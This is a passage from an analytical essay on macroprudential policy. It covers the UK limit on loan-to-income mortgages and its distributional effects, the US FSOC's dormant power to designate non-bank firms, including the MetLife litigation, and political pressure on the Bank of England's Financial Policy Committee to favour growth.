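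Officials may also lean the other way and demand too much safety, because people will blame them for a crisis but will seldom trace slow growth back to a capital rule. This pressure is probably strongest just after a crash, when people remember the damage, and weakest late in a boom, when caution would do the most good.

A committee can reduce inaction bias by changing what happens when it does nothing. The British committee's normal buffer is about 2 per cent, so banks hold some releasable capital even if the committee takes no action during a boom. It can remove that protection only by making a decision and explaining it in public.

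### Judging the reasons instead

Since results take so long to appear, outsiders might judge a committee by the reasons it gives. Demekas therefore suggests that a parliament or council should regularly make officials defend their decisions, an idea he borrows from work on "discursive governance" for regulators.

Examining a committee's reasons can show that it ignores evidence, contradicts its earlier statements or repeats what banks have told it. This is much less likely to reveal an error that everyone shares. Before 2008, regulators could have explained fluently and sincerely why they thought markets priced risk correctly, and most of the experts qualified to challenge them would have agreed. Examining reasons works only if some of the people asking the questions start from different assumptions.

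Reasons are more useful when they include predictions that could prove wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good committee's predictions about moderate shocks are right nine times in ten and a bad committee's six times in ten. Each correct prediction favours the good committee by 1.5 to 1, and each wrong one favours the bad committee by 4 to 1. Eight correct predictions in a row would favour the good committee by more than 20 to 1. At one prediction a year, that would take eight years instead of 97.

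The 2023 standard for pension funds is specific enough to be proved inadequate, unlike a call for closer monitoring such as the one in 2018. If gilt rates rise by 2 percentage points and the funds again have to sell in a panic, it will be clear that the regulators did not secure the resilience they promised. Such predictions mostly concern moderate shocks, though, and a severe crisis may break connections that moderate shocks never strain. A good record on these predictions would justify trusting the committee's grasp of familiar dangers, but would justify much less confidence about a kind of collapse that nobody has yet seen.

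## Who bears the costs, and may unelected officials decide that?

The costs of preventing a crisis can be much easier to see than the benefits. If a bank refuses a couple a mortgage because it has already made too many large ones, the couple can see exactly what they have lost. This makes housing a good test of whether unelected officials may make decisions that leave some households worse off.

### The British limit on large mortgages

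In June 2014 the Financial Policy Committee recommended that the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority limit large mortgages. Loans of 4.5 or more times the borrower's income could make up no more than 15 per cent of the number of new mortgages each lender made. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *High loan to income lending* (2026), the limit was meant to stop households taking on so much debt that a shock would destabilise the economy, and in turn the lenders.

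Bowe (2022), in *Household indebtedness and financial stability*, a speech she gave as an outside member of the committee, described two ways household debt can harm the economy. Families with heavy debts cut their spending sharply when their pay falls or mortgage rates rise, which deepens a recession. Some also fall behind on their payments, so lenders lose money and lend less to everyone else.

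Suppose two couples each earn £60,000 a year, which puts the line at £270,000. One wants to borrow £269,000 and the other £271,000, and only the second loan counts towards the lender's quota. If the lender has room in its quota, it can make both loans. If it doesn't, the second couple can still get a mortgage by adding a little over £1,000 to their deposit. A couple on the same pay who need £300,000 would have to find another £30,000, which some people can get from their parents. The limit is defined by income, but among people who earn the same, it falls hardest on those with no savings or family money.

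A lender that makes 10,000 mortgages a year may make 1,500 large ones. Beyond that, each further large loan requires about six more ordinary ones. Most lenders stopped short of the limit to avoid breaching it by accident, so the regulator counts a lender as constrained once large loans reach 12.5 per cent of its total, or 1,250 loans in this case.

The quota counts loans, whatever their size, so a lender close to its limit has a reason to favour richer customers. At five times salary, a customer earning £40,000 borrows £200,000 and one earning £150,000 borrows £750,000. Each loan takes one place in the quota, but if the lender earns 1 per cent a year on the money, the smaller loan brings in £2,000 a year and the larger one £7,500.

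### Who lost access to credit

For most of the time the limit was in force, lenders as a whole stayed well below it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to CP6/26* (2026) reports that about 43 lenders a year were subject to the limit and together made an average of 850,000 new mortgages a year. Of these, 76,000 (about 9 per cent) were large, while the limit would have allowed 127,500. In a typical quarter the limit constrained only five lenders, with about 18 per cent of the market, so many applicants refused by one lender could have gone to another.

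First-time buyers took 43 per cent of the large loans, and borrowers in the middle half of the income range took about 56 per cent. About half of the large loans went to people in London and the South East. But these figures cover only people who got a large loan. The regulators do not collect data on rejected applications, or on people who never applied because they expected a refusal, so official statistics cannot show who lost out.

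*Macroprudential Policy, Mortgage Cycles and Distributional Effects*, by José-Luis Peydró, Francesc Rodriguez-Tous and two co-authors, uses individual loan records from the British mortgage register to compare lenders that the 2014 limit constrained with lenders that still had room under it. The constrained lenders made fewer large loans and charged more for them, and the effect was stronger for people on low incomes. Other lenders largely filled the gap for better-off borrowers but not for poorer ones. The researchers think the other lenders feared that the poorer applicants whom rivals had turned away would be the riskiest.

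The same study found that the limit, which kept some poorer households from buying a home, protected others who already owned one. House prices grew more slowly in the areas where the limit had most effect. When the Brexit referendum set off a housing market correction, prices there held up better and low-income borrowers defaulted less.

Ireland's central bank introduced stricter mortgage limits in February 2015. Most loans could be no more than 3.5 times the borrower's income. A first-time buyer had to put down 10 per cent of the first €220,000 of the price and 20 per cent of anything above that, so a home costing €300,000 required a deposit of €38,000. Banks could exceed the limits for a set share of their lending. *The Anatomy of the Transmission of Macroprudential Policies*, by Viral Acharya and four co-authors, used loan-level data from supervisors and found that mortgage lending shifted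 from lower-income to higher-income borrowers and from cities to rural counties. House prices rose more slowly in the markets where they had been rising fastest, which was the aim. The banks most affected by the limits also took more risk in securities and in loans to companies.

The British and Irish evidence points the same way on who lost credit, but it does not show how many of those people were better off without the loan.

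### Withdrawing one rule and loosening another

In 2014 the British committee had also recommended an affordability test, which required lenders to check that a borrower could still pay if interest rates rose by 3 percentage points. On a £200,000 mortgage over 25 years, a rise from 4.5 to 7.5 per cent would increase the monthly payment from about £1,110 to about £1,480. Most large lenders were already testing borrowers at around 7 per cent, so the recommendation mainly stopped them from relaxing their own standards.

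The committee withdrew the test in 2022. Bowe explained that Bank staff had studied individual loans and found that the test added little to the limit on large mortgages and the FCA's rules, which require lenders to allow for a rise in interest rates of at least 1 percentage point. The test was also tied to lenders' standard variable rates, so nobody could be sure how strict it would become as the Bank of England changed interest rates. A minority of respondents to the committee's consultation objected that the economy was getting worse and that people might take on loans they couldn't afford. Bowe replied that the limit and the FCA's rules would continue to prevent this.

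Both protections have since loosened. After the FCA issued a statement on its mortgage rules in March 2025, lenders began using lower interest rates in their affordability tests. In July the committee observed that some lenders had reached their quota of large loans while others had little interest in using theirs. It recommended letting individual lenders exceed 15 per cent as long as the market as a whole stayed consistent with that figure, and lenders could apply to do so immediately.

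The regulators consulted on permanent rules until 1 July 2026 and have now adopted them. Under these rules, individual lenders may exceed 15 per cent, but the market-wide limit remains, and the Prudential Regulation Authority will publish the market's total every quarter (FCA, *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios*, 2026).

If the total goes too high, the regulators can tell lenders above 15 per cent to cut back gradually. In the consultation's example, a lender cuts its excess over 15 per cent by a fifth each quarter, so a lender at 25 per cent would fall to 23 per cent after one quarter and about 19 per cent after a year. The regulators have not fixed the fraction in advance, and they may take no action if they expect the overshoot to last only one quarter. They expect cuts to take about three quarters to show up fully in the data. Gradual cuts avoid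 sudden refusals, but they could be too slow for a fast boom.

Lenders have been competing to make larger loans. Santander now lends up to six times salary to first-time buyers who earn at least £45,000, as *Santander raises loan-to-income ratio to six times salary* (Loc, 2026) reported in November. Nationwide, Barclays, NatWest and HSBC already offered the same multiple. Santander's previous limit was 5.5 times salary, so the maximum loan for a buyer earning £100,000 has risen from £550,000 to £600,000. Mortgage broker Joseph Lane warned that this could push up asking prices where few homes are for sale. If everyone bidding for a house can borrow £50,000 more, much of the money may go to the seller. Loosening the limit therefore also makes some people richer at others' expense, including existing owners who had no part in the decision.

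The timing carries some risk. The FCA's *Commentary on Mortgage lending statistics Q2 2026* (2026) shows that loans worth more than 90 per cent of the home's value made up 8.4 per cent of lending, the highest share since 2008. In November the Bank of England judged that households were resilient overall but that higher interest rates and living costs were reducing some families' financial headroom.

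### Distributional effects and distributional choices

Tucker accepts that officials' policies will have distributional effects, but would not let officials make choices that are mainly about who gains and who loses. One way to tell an effect from a choice is to ask whether the policy would have failed if different people had gained or lost. A grant for first-time buyers fails if landlords collect it. A cap on large mortgages works equally well whether the people who miss out are nurses in Leeds or accountants in London, so long as total household debt stays within bounds. By this test the cap is not a distributional choice, although it has distributional effects.

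Tucker also distinguishes between banning a product and capping its share of a lender's portfolio. He thinks a ban on mortgages above 4.5 times income needs the approval of elected politicians, because it directly takes an option away from households, including many who would have repaid without difficulty. If officials instead cap the share of such loans that a lender may hold, they are not forbidding any household to borrow, and they are doing the job legislators gave them, which is to control risks to lenders and the financial system.

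A ban on large mortgages that is meant to protect banks also passes the test of purpose, because it would protect them no matter who lost out. Tucker's line must therefore depend on how directly officials deprive people of loans, which may not matter to a family that cannot get one. Suppose 170,000 of the 850,000 people who take out a mortgage each year want a large one. If large loans are capped at 15 per cent of all mortgages, 42,500 of those people go without one. A cap of 1 per cent leaves out 161,500, and a ban leaves out all 170,000. The 1 per cent cap therefore has nearly the same effect as a ban, though it limits only lenders' portfolios.

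A cap may be less fair than a ban. A ban treats a surgeon and a nurse alike if both want to borrow five times their income. Under a cap, the lender decides who gets the limited number of these loans, and it has reason to prefer the surgeon. Officials can truthfully say that they refused nobody, and the nurse cannot easily find out whether she was turned down because of the lender, the regulator or her own finances.

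Still, a loose cap, unlike a ban, leaves room for people who can safely carry a large loan, and someone refused by one lender can try another, as most British applicants could while the market was far below its limit. The strength of Tucker's distinction therefore depends mainly on how tight the cap is. Politicians who approve a cap without saying how tight it may become have decided little about how it will affect households.

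The British limit also fits poorly with Tucker's view that elected governments should deal with households' excessive debts, a task he thinks comes close to fiscal policy, where distributional choices are unavoidable. In 2025 the committee defended the limit partly as protection against large cuts in consumer spending by households with too much debt. The Prudential Regulation Authority was content to drop the 15 per cent limit for each lender, as far as the lenders' own soundness was concerned, because other rules cover those risks. That leaves a limit on the whole market, aimed mainly at household debt. The regulators reply, reasonably, that a slump caused by indebted households would eventually threaten the banks too. But accepting such an indirect connection would justify officials in regulating almost anything that affects how much people spend.

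### Singling out Auckland

New Zealand is the hard case for Tucker's distinction. In October 2013 its central bank, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, limited loans above 80 per cent of a home's value to a tenth of banks' new lending. In 2015 it eased the limit outside Auckland, the largest city, where prices were rising fastest. It also set a stricter limit for landlords buying in Auckland, most of whom then needed a deposit of 30 per cent. On a flat priced at NZ$800,000, that raised the deposit from NZ$160,000 to NZ$240,000.

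These were limits on lenders' portfolios, which officials may set on Tucker's account. But the officials had singled out a city and a kind of buyer. There was a case for singling out Auckland, because the danger was concentrated there and a uniform limit would have restricted buyers in towns where prices were flat. Officials would presumably have picked Christchurch if the boom had been there. Singling out landlords is harder to defend in this way, because it also favours people buying a home to live in, which many voters would support for reasons unrelated to bank safety.

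A uniform rule can affect regions just as unevenly. About half of Britain's large mortgages go to London and the South East, so a national limit falls mostly on buyers there, though it doesn't name them. The New Zealand rule at least named Auckland, so people there knew that officials had singled out their city and could complain. The Reserve Bank also had some political backing, since its 2013 agreement with the Finance Minister listed such limits among its tools. But the agreement did not settle who should face the strictest terms, and a minister could reasonably expect to be asked before officials aim a limit at a single city.

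### Crises have losers too

Defenders of these limits reply that doing nothing is also a decision about who bears the costs. People lose their jobs in a crash, including many who never took out a large mortgage, and poorer households have less to fall back on. Bowe made a similar point about rising prices in 2022, when lower-income households found it hardest to adjust their spending.

An invented example shows the limits of this reply. In a town with 10,000 workers, a mortgage cap stops 20 families a year from buying a home. A crash would put 400 people out of work, and the cap lowers the yearly chance of a crash by one percentage point, so it saves four jobs a year on average. Some people would gladly delay 20 purchases to save four jobs, particularly if the families can buy a few years later and the workers might never find jobs as good. Others would refuse, and no economic model can show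 that they are wrong.

The example answers the complaint that the cap harms people while inaction harms nobody. It does not show that officials should decide how many delayed purchases one job is worth. When defenders of a limit stress that it protects the poor, they make it look more like a choice about who should gain, which Tucker would leave to politicians. Officials have a stronger case when they defend a limit by the total danger it removes, though that argument is less likely to persuade people.

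### Did politicians approve the losses?

The other reply is that elected politicians foresaw these effects and accepted them. Any legislator could have foreseen that a limit on large mortgages would stop some people from buying. Parliament gave the committee its task, and both Houses have approved its power to order regulators to limit home loans. Ministers can object in public every year. When the Prudential Regulation Authority changed the rules in 2026, it also had to consider the Treasury's recommendations, including the government's commitment to make home ownership easier.

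But the committee introduced the 2014 limit as a recommendation, which required no vote in Parliament, and it chose the figures of 4.5 times income and 15 per cent itself. Ministers have since tended to present these figures as the committee's. In September 2025 an MP asked the Treasury what assessment it had made of how loans above 4.5 times income would affect lenders' stability. Rigby (2025), the Treasury minister who answered, said that the committee sets the limit and had judged that it still gave appropriate protection.

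It is also doubtful that politicians could have accepted losses that nobody had measured. The regulator acknowledged that the limit might fall harder on younger people, who are more likely to want large loans, and it expected the new flexibility to reduce this problem. But the 2026 analysis of costs and benefits did not estimate how many people the old limit had kept out of the market, because the data do not exist. It also relied on the committee's July 2025 judgement of how much safer the limit makes the economy, without reconsidering it.

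This was tolerable while large loans across the market stayed well below the 15 per cent limit, but it will matter more if they reach it. Regulators will then choose how fast lenders must cut back and lenders will choose which applicants to refuse, and neither decision will need an elected politician's approval.

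## What happened to the US council's power to designate firms?

The strongest power of the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) is to designate individual non-bank companies, which the Federal Reserve then supervises and holds to stricter standards. British law, by contrast, forbids the Financial Policy Committee to aim a direction at a single named firm. A family that cannot get a mortgage may never learn which rule stopped it, but a designated company knows what it stands to lose and can afford good lawyers. The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014 and none since. All four have shed the status, so no non-bank company has it today.

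### How a designation works

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act covers only companies whose business is at least 85 per cent financial, measured by either revenue or assets. The council may designate such a company if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability, or if its size, connections or mix of activities could do so, whether or not it is in distress. Members must consider ten listed factors, including how much the company has borrowed, how much it relies on short-term funding and how closely other regulators already watch it. They may add other risk-related factors they think appropriate.

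The council reviewed the four companies it designated in three stages, which the federal judge Rosemary Collyer described in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). Staff first applied a few numerical measures, such as total assets and the share of short-term debt, to a large group of companies. They then looked more closely at the companies that stood out, using public information and information from the companies' regulators. A company learned that it was under review only if it reached the third stage, when it could submit documents and ask for a hearing.

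With all ten voting seats filled, a designation needs seven votes to reach the required two-thirds majority, and the Treasury Secretary can block it even if the other nine members support it. If a company is designated, the Federal Reserve must set standards for its capital, borrowing, ready cash and risk management, and require a plan for winding it up if it fails.

A designated company has 30 days to challenge the decision in federal court. The judge may overturn it only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", a lenient test that officials normally pass if they considered the relevant factors and gave a rational explanation. The council must also reconsider each designation every year, and it can lift one by the same two-thirds vote.

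### The four companies

| Company | Business | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | Lending | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote |
| Prudential Financial | Insurance | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | Insurance | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

GE Capital is the best example of the power working. Before the council released it from designation, the company had sold $272 billion of its assets, cut its short-term funding by 86 per cent and reorganised itself, according to the Congressional Research Service. Designation gave the company an incentive to become less dangerous, and it did, though its parent, General Electric, may also have had commercial reasons to shrink its lending arm.

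The other two releases are harder to defend. Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury Secretary, said in 2019 that designation had encouraged all these companies to reduce their risks. Yet Prudential's total assets grew between its designation and its release. The council published a 66-page explanation of the release but blacked out much of the evidence, and some of what remained suggested that Prudential was as important to the financial system as before.

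The Federal Reserve proposed standards for designated non-bank companies but never finalised them, because it struggled to adapt bank rules to insurers. The four companies were therefore never subject to the rules that designation was supposed to trigger, and nobody can tell whether those rules would have made them safer.

### MetLife goes to court

In July 2013 the council told MetLife, the country's largest life insurer, that it had reached the third stage of review. Over the next year or so, MetLife's representatives met the council's staff 12 times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. On 18 December 2014 the council voted nine to one to designate it.

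The council expected trouble at MetLife to spread in two ways. MetLife's creditors could suffer large losses, and the company might have to sell its investments quickly, which would lower the value of the same investments held by others. Members also concluded that existing regulators could not prevent this and that such a complicated company would take a long time to wind up.

MetLife sued, arguing among other things that it was not eligible because more than 30 per cent of its assets were abroad and the law's definition of financial activities covered only American ones. Collyer rejected that argument but overturned the designation on 30 March 2016, because the council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company.

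Her ruling on the likelihood of distress rested on the council's guidance, which sorted the factors in the law into six groups. Three of them (size, connections with other firms, and how easily others could replace the company's services) showed how far the damage would spread if the company got into trouble. The council described the other three (borrowing, reliance on short-term funding, and existing supervision) as showing how vulnerable the company was to getting into trouble.

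With MetLife, the council assumed that the company was in distress and considered only what would follow. It told the court that it had reasonably declined to estimate how likely distress was. Collyer held that this reversed the council's earlier position. She wrote that an agency may change its interpretation of a law if it explains why, but the council insisted that it had changed nothing.

She found a similar reversal in how the council used the word "threat". Its guidance required a threat to involve a disruption severe enough to significantly damage the wider economy. According to a later summary by the council's staff in FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), she objected that the council had not adequately specified and quantified how MetLife's troubles would cause that damage.

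Collyer's ruling on costs relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for deciding to regulate power plants without considering the cost. She found it unreasonable for the council to count the benefits of standards that the Federal Reserve had not yet written while ignoring what those standards would cost.

The government appealed. FSOC's *Brief for Appellant* (2016) argued, in part, that Congress had allowed for the inherent uncertainty of financial crises and that the guidance never committed the council to assessing how likely a company was to fail. The *Professors of Administrative Law and Financial Regulation Amicus Brief* (2016), signed by Gillian Metzger, argued that Collyer had misread both Dodd-Frank and the Supreme Court's decision.

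Better Markets (2016), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, pointed out that the law lets the council add only "risk-related" factors, and that a company's compliance costs are not a risk to anybody else. This is a good reading of the text, but the same clause also lets the council decide which factors are "appropriate", and the Supreme Court had relied on that word when it required the Environmental Protection Agency to consider costs.

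The first Trump administration dropped the appeal, so no higher court settled the matter. The ruling does not bind other judges, and a designated company can sue either in Washington or where it has its head office. The Congressional Research Service still expects the ruling to make future designations harder to defend.

### Could anyone have supplied the evidence?

Critics of the ruling can dispute its reading of the law. More fundamentally, they can argue that nobody can show how likely a rare danger is or put a reliable price on avoiding it, so a court that demands such evidence will always side with the company. In May 2026, when the council proposed to adopt similar tests, three campaign groups made a large part of this argument in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026). They wrote that a company's costs are far easier to calculate than the benefits of avoiding a crisis, and that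 firms can look healthy until just before they fail.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the failure of a large insurer would cost the economy $500 billion, and supervision by the Federal Reserve would halve the chance of failure but cost the company $200 million a year. If the insurer has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, supervision saves the country an average of $2.5 billion a year, more than ten times its cost. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, supervision saves $25 million a year, an eighth of its cost. Supervision is worth its cost only if the chance is above about 1 in 1,250.

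The company's accountants can document the $200 million, but nobody can document the company's chance of failure with anything like the accuracy needed. An insurer's long clean record is weak evidence of that chance, just as quiet years are weak evidence of how well a committee works. Even with losses from 185 banks, two Bank of England models gave very different estimates of the chance of a crisis, and the council had to judge a single insurer.

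The wording of the law also supports the critics. Congress asked whether distress at a company *could* threaten the financial system, and the council can answer that without estimating how likely the distress is.

There are good replies, though. Every time lenders buy a company's bonds, they estimate the chance that it will default, so there is some evidence of likelihood, though it is poor. Silicon Valley Bank, one of the campaigners' two examples of firms that looked healthy before they failed, is a weaker example than it seems, because Federal Reserve supervisors had noticed its problems. If the council never considers the likelihood of distress, it could designate almost any very large company, since distress at a big enough firm will always hurt somebody.

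The objection also overstates what Collyer demanded about likelihood. She held the council to its own published guidance, and the council could have avoided the requirement by openly rewriting the guidance and giving its reasons, as it did seven years later.

Her ruling on costs is harder to get around because it does not depend on the guidance. But the council could consider costs without putting a precise figure on every benefit. It could publish a range, list the assumptions behind it and explain why it thinks the benefits are probably larger, as the Bank's economists did for capital. Whether a judge would accept this is uncertain.

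The most awkward problem in the MetLife case was that the law let the council designate a company before the Federal Reserve had written any standards for it, so nobody could estimate what supervision would cost or how much good it would do. Lawmakers who create a similar power for another industry, as some people propose for AI developers, could avoid this problem by requiring the standards to be written first.

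### Rewriting the guidance

The law sets out little procedure, so the council explains in published guidance how it will use its power. Each change of party in the White House since 2017 has led to a rewrite of that guidance. The council adopted new versions in 2019 and 2023 and proposed another in March 2026.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a threat | "Significant" damage to the economy | "Severe" damage | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe" damage |
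| Try regulating activities first? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess how likely the company is to get into distress? | Disputed in the MetLife case | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weigh costs against benefits? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The "activities-based approach" in the 2019 guidance means dealing with a risky practice wherever it occurs. Suppose several insurers lend out their securities for cash and invest the cash in assets that are slow to sell. Under this approach, the council would ask the insurers' regulators to limit the practice at all of these companies. With designation, it would place the insurer that did most of it under Federal Reserve supervision.

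Regulating the practice treats competitors alike and uses officials who already know the industry. But the council can only ask regulators to adopt such rules, and according to the Congressional Research Service, they have adopted almost none since 2019.

The council under President Biden dropped the 2019 tests as "unwarranted hurdles". All ten voting members approved the change on 3 November 2023 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2023). On paper this made designation easier than it had ever been, but the council did not go on to designate any firms.

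CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general of the member agencies, found that the council's committee on designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required it to meet every quarter. The council said this was because it had not selected any company for designation. The auditors suggested amending the charter so that the committee would have to meet only when a company is under in-depth review. They declined to judge whether the 2023 guidance was good enough, because the council was about to replace it.

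The replacement, FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), restores the 2019 tests and adds to them. Before designating a company, the council would tell the company how it could remove the danger. The council could also write to a regulator about a risk and ask it to say by a deadline what it proposed to do. This resembles the British "comply or explain" rule and could make it harder for an agency to ignore a warning quietly, though the agency could still decline to act.

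According to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2026), staff told members in March that the proposal was meant to set the bar for designation "very high". Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, supported that aim. Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, went further and called designation a flawed idea that only Congress could fix. Travis Hill, who chairs the agency that insures bank deposits, said designation inevitably meant picking winners and losers.

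Jonathan Gould, who heads the regulator of national banks, was on the team of lawyers and consultants that helped MetLife in 2014. He called the government's treatment of the company one of the worst abuses of power he had seen in his career. One can discount his view because of that history, but not Powell's.

Hill's complaint resembles the dispute over New Zealand's stricter mortgage limits for Auckland. In both cases, officials single out the place or company they consider dangerous, and its competitors benefit. The council would have a stronger case if it could show that it had chosen the most dangerous company, but its published evidence on Prudential gives little confidence that it could.

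The public had until 14 May 2026 to comment. In July the Treasury reported that the council would keep working to finalise the guidance, but no final version had appeared by early December. The 2023 guidance therefore still applies, so the council has the most permissive rules on designation but does not want to designate any firms.

H.R. 3682, a bill in the House of Representatives, would write one of the tests into law. Before designating a company, the council would have to consider whether some other action could reduce the risk. A later administration could not undo that requirement by issuing new guidance.

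### The council under Scott Bessent

In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent shifted the council's focus, telling members that economic growth and economic security would guide its work. By economic security he meant secure production at home and reliable access to resources from abroad. He argued that growth makes the financial system safer because profitable banks build up capital and prosperous households are less likely to default. He also complained that past efforts to protect the system had often produced burdensome and duplicative rules.

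The 2026 proposal applies the same reasoning to the council's analysis of risk. It would count regulations that hold back growth as a potential risk to financial stability. This is partly reasonable, since banks do badly in a stagnant economy, but a lending boom also looks like healthy growth while it lasts.

The council's staff now work through groups on market resilience, household finances and AI, and run exercises to prepare for a crisis. The AI group has to help regulators use the technology, find rules that discourage financial firms from using it, and assess how the rush of investment in AI could affect financial stability. Bessent has urged member agencies to remove regulations that might discourage experimenting with AI. In March 2026 a committee of the council's staff recommended monitoring how much the largest cloud-computing companies borrow to build data centres, including obligations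 that might not show fully on their balance sheets.

At the meeting on 15 July, members heard about a rehearsal for a geopolitical crisis and four round-table discussions on AI with industry, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Readout* (2026). The next meeting, on 29 September, covered household debt, fraud and the simplification of bank supervision, according to the Treasury's account, which the news site Newsroom America republished as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). Staff judged the financial system resilient. The guidance on designation was not among the topics listed.

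Members also approved a budget of $9,337,069 for fiscal 2027, which pays for the council's office at the Treasury and the office of its insurance expert. That is roughly 15 per cent less, before inflation, than the $11 million or so the council had in fiscal 2024, when it had 36 staff. The Office of Financial Research, which collects data for the council and is much larger, was due to have fewer employees in fiscal 2026 than at any time since its early years.

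The council's money comes from a charge on the largest banks, so Congress does not vote on it each year. But the Treasury Secretary sets the budget, and its size has depended on who held the office. It grew under Barack Obama's Secretaries, shrank under Mnuchin and grew again under Janet Yellen.

### Why the power fell out of use

The legal scholar Paolo Saguato blames flaws in the council's design. Rohit Chopra, who sat on the council as director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, called a council without real power a "book report club". Defenders of the present arrangement think elected politicians and courts have simply kept unelected officials in check.

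The history of the four designations strongly supports the argument about design. The council took more than a year after finishing its rules to designate anyone, and it stopped at four companies, which could then complain that their rivals had escaped. Three were insurers, which American states regulate, so the industry could portray designation as a covert federal takeover. Investment banks had been central to the crisis, yet the council designated no securities firm. When it considered designating fund managers, the industry resisted, reportedly with help from the SEC, whose chair sits on the council. Tucker's worry that regulators will protect the industries they oversee seems justified here.

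The council's other designation power, over payment and clearing systems, has caused hardly any trouble. The eight systems it designated kept their existing regulators, faced requirements similar to the old ones, and gained access to the Federal Reserve's lending and accounts. A company designated under section 113 got a second regulator, became subject to rules that had not yet been written, and received nothing in return. Congress could probably have made the section 113 power last longer by offering companies better terms and having the Federal Reserve write the rules before any company was designated.

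Chopra's phrase fits much of what the council publishes. Its annual reports run to hundreds of pages, repeat many topics from year to year, and mostly advise agencies to keep monitoring a risk or continue what they are doing. But the council has sometimes mattered. Its 2012 recommendations on money market funds reportedly came at the request of the SEC's chair, who could not get a majority of the other commissioners to vote for reform. The council helped by giving the chair a way around reluctant colleagues, and the SEC later adopted new rules.

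The council also has legal power, since designation binds both the company and the Federal Reserve. It has emergency powers too, though it has never used them. For instance, if it finds a grave threat to financial stability, the Federal Reserve can limit a large bank's debt to 15 times its capital.

Those who see the outcome as proper democratic control can point out that Congress deliberately gave the Treasury Secretary a veto. The Secretary answers to an elected president, and voters have twice elected one who wanted fewer designations. The court did its job by making officials follow their own rules. An agency that can place one named company under a costly new regulator needs stronger checks than one that sets a general limit on lending.

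Congress has never repealed section 113, which weakens this defence. Administrations have instead made the power dormant by rewriting guidance, dropping an appeal and not looking for candidates, none of which required a vote in Congress. Tucker predicted something like this for committees led by a minister, where the standard can weaken without legislators deciding to change it. The council did, however, make its largest changes openly, after asking for public comment.

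Political control cannot be the whole explanation, because the council under Yellen made designation easier and still designated no firms. It then had only a little over a year before the next administration took office, less time than the first round of designations had taken. A power will often go unused if using it takes longer than its supporters are likely to stay in office.

Congress could remove the vote and make supervision automatic above a certain size, as it does for large banks. The council would no longer need to prove anything about a particular company, and no Treasury Secretary could block supervision. But size means different things in different industries. An insurer with $300 billion of assets owns them and owes money against them, while a fund manager with $300 billion mostly manages clients' money, and the clients bear any losses. Congress would have to set a separate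 threshold for each industry, and companies just above each threshold would have a strong incentive to lobby to raise it.

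## Do the committees hold firm when governments want growth?

A US Treasury Secretary can decide alone not to use the power to designate firms. Britain's committee has more protection from ministers, so it is a fairer test of whether delegation solves the commitment problem. Between 2024 and 2026, two Chancellors pressed the committee to help the economy grow. In December 2025 it lowered its benchmark for the major banks' Tier 1 capital from about 14 to about 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. *Bank of England to loosen capital rules for lenders* (Makortoff, 2025) described this as the first loosening of capital rules for high street banks since the 2008 crash.

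### What ministers may ask for

By law, the committee must pursue financial stability and, "subject to that", support the government's economic policy. Suppose ministers want cheaper loans for small firms. The committee must refuse any change it thinks would endanger the banks, but if two options would keep the banks equally safe, it should choose the one that makes the loans cheaper.

Many real choices fall between these cases. A slightly lower capital requirement makes a crisis slightly more likely and loans slightly cheaper. Although stability comes first in the law, the committee trades some safety for cheaper loans even before it considers its secondary objective, because its benchmark is the capital ratio it thinks most likely to maximise long-run growth. A Chancellor who wants growth is therefore looking for the same ratio as the committee, and the two can disagree only about the estimates.

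Ministers also want the financial industry itself to succeed, which the benchmark leaves out. In HM Treasury's *Recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2024), Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, called the sector's growth and competitiveness the government's "top priority". Banks can grow and win business from foreign rivals without making the rest of the country richer.

### Three letters and two replies

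In that letter, dated 14 November 2024, Reeves asked the committee to find ways for the financial system to contribute more to growth "without undermining financial stability". In *Response from the Financial Policy Committee*, Bailey (2024) agreed. He accepted that making the system more resilient can slow growth in the short term, and promised that the committee would be open about any conflict between its two objectives.

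Reeves went further on 26 November 2025, telling the committee in a letter that HM Treasury published that Britain must "regulate for risk and for growth". She wanted the committee's existing review of bank capital to find the "optimal balance" between resilience, growth and competitiveness. In his reply, Bailey (2025) reported the new benchmark and listed the review among the ways the committee had supported its secondary objective. He also warned that materially lower requirements could significantly reduce GDP in the long run.

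By the autumn of 2026 Andy Burnham was Prime Minister and John Healey was Chancellor (Institute for Government, *Budget 2026*, 2026), but the government was still making similar requests. In his letter of 28 October, published by HM Treasury, Healey asked for the committee's latest reforms "as quickly as possible". He expected further proposals on overlapping capital requirements for lending in Britain, and he wanted the committee to consider how its mortgage limit could do more for home ownership. The committee sent its last two replies on 18 and 19 December, so it probably hasn't answered Healey yet.

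### Why 13 per cent?

The benchmark does not bind any bank. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls it a reference point that shapes the requirements the Prudential Regulation Authority sets. Those requirements were already falling as a share of risk-weighted assets, and several banks and industry groups told the committee that the new benchmark largely reflected that fall. They expected it to have little effect by itself on how much capital banks chose to hold.

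The committee gave three main reasons for the change. Some banks had become less important to the system, officials had improved the way they measured risk, and banks' average risk weights had fallen.

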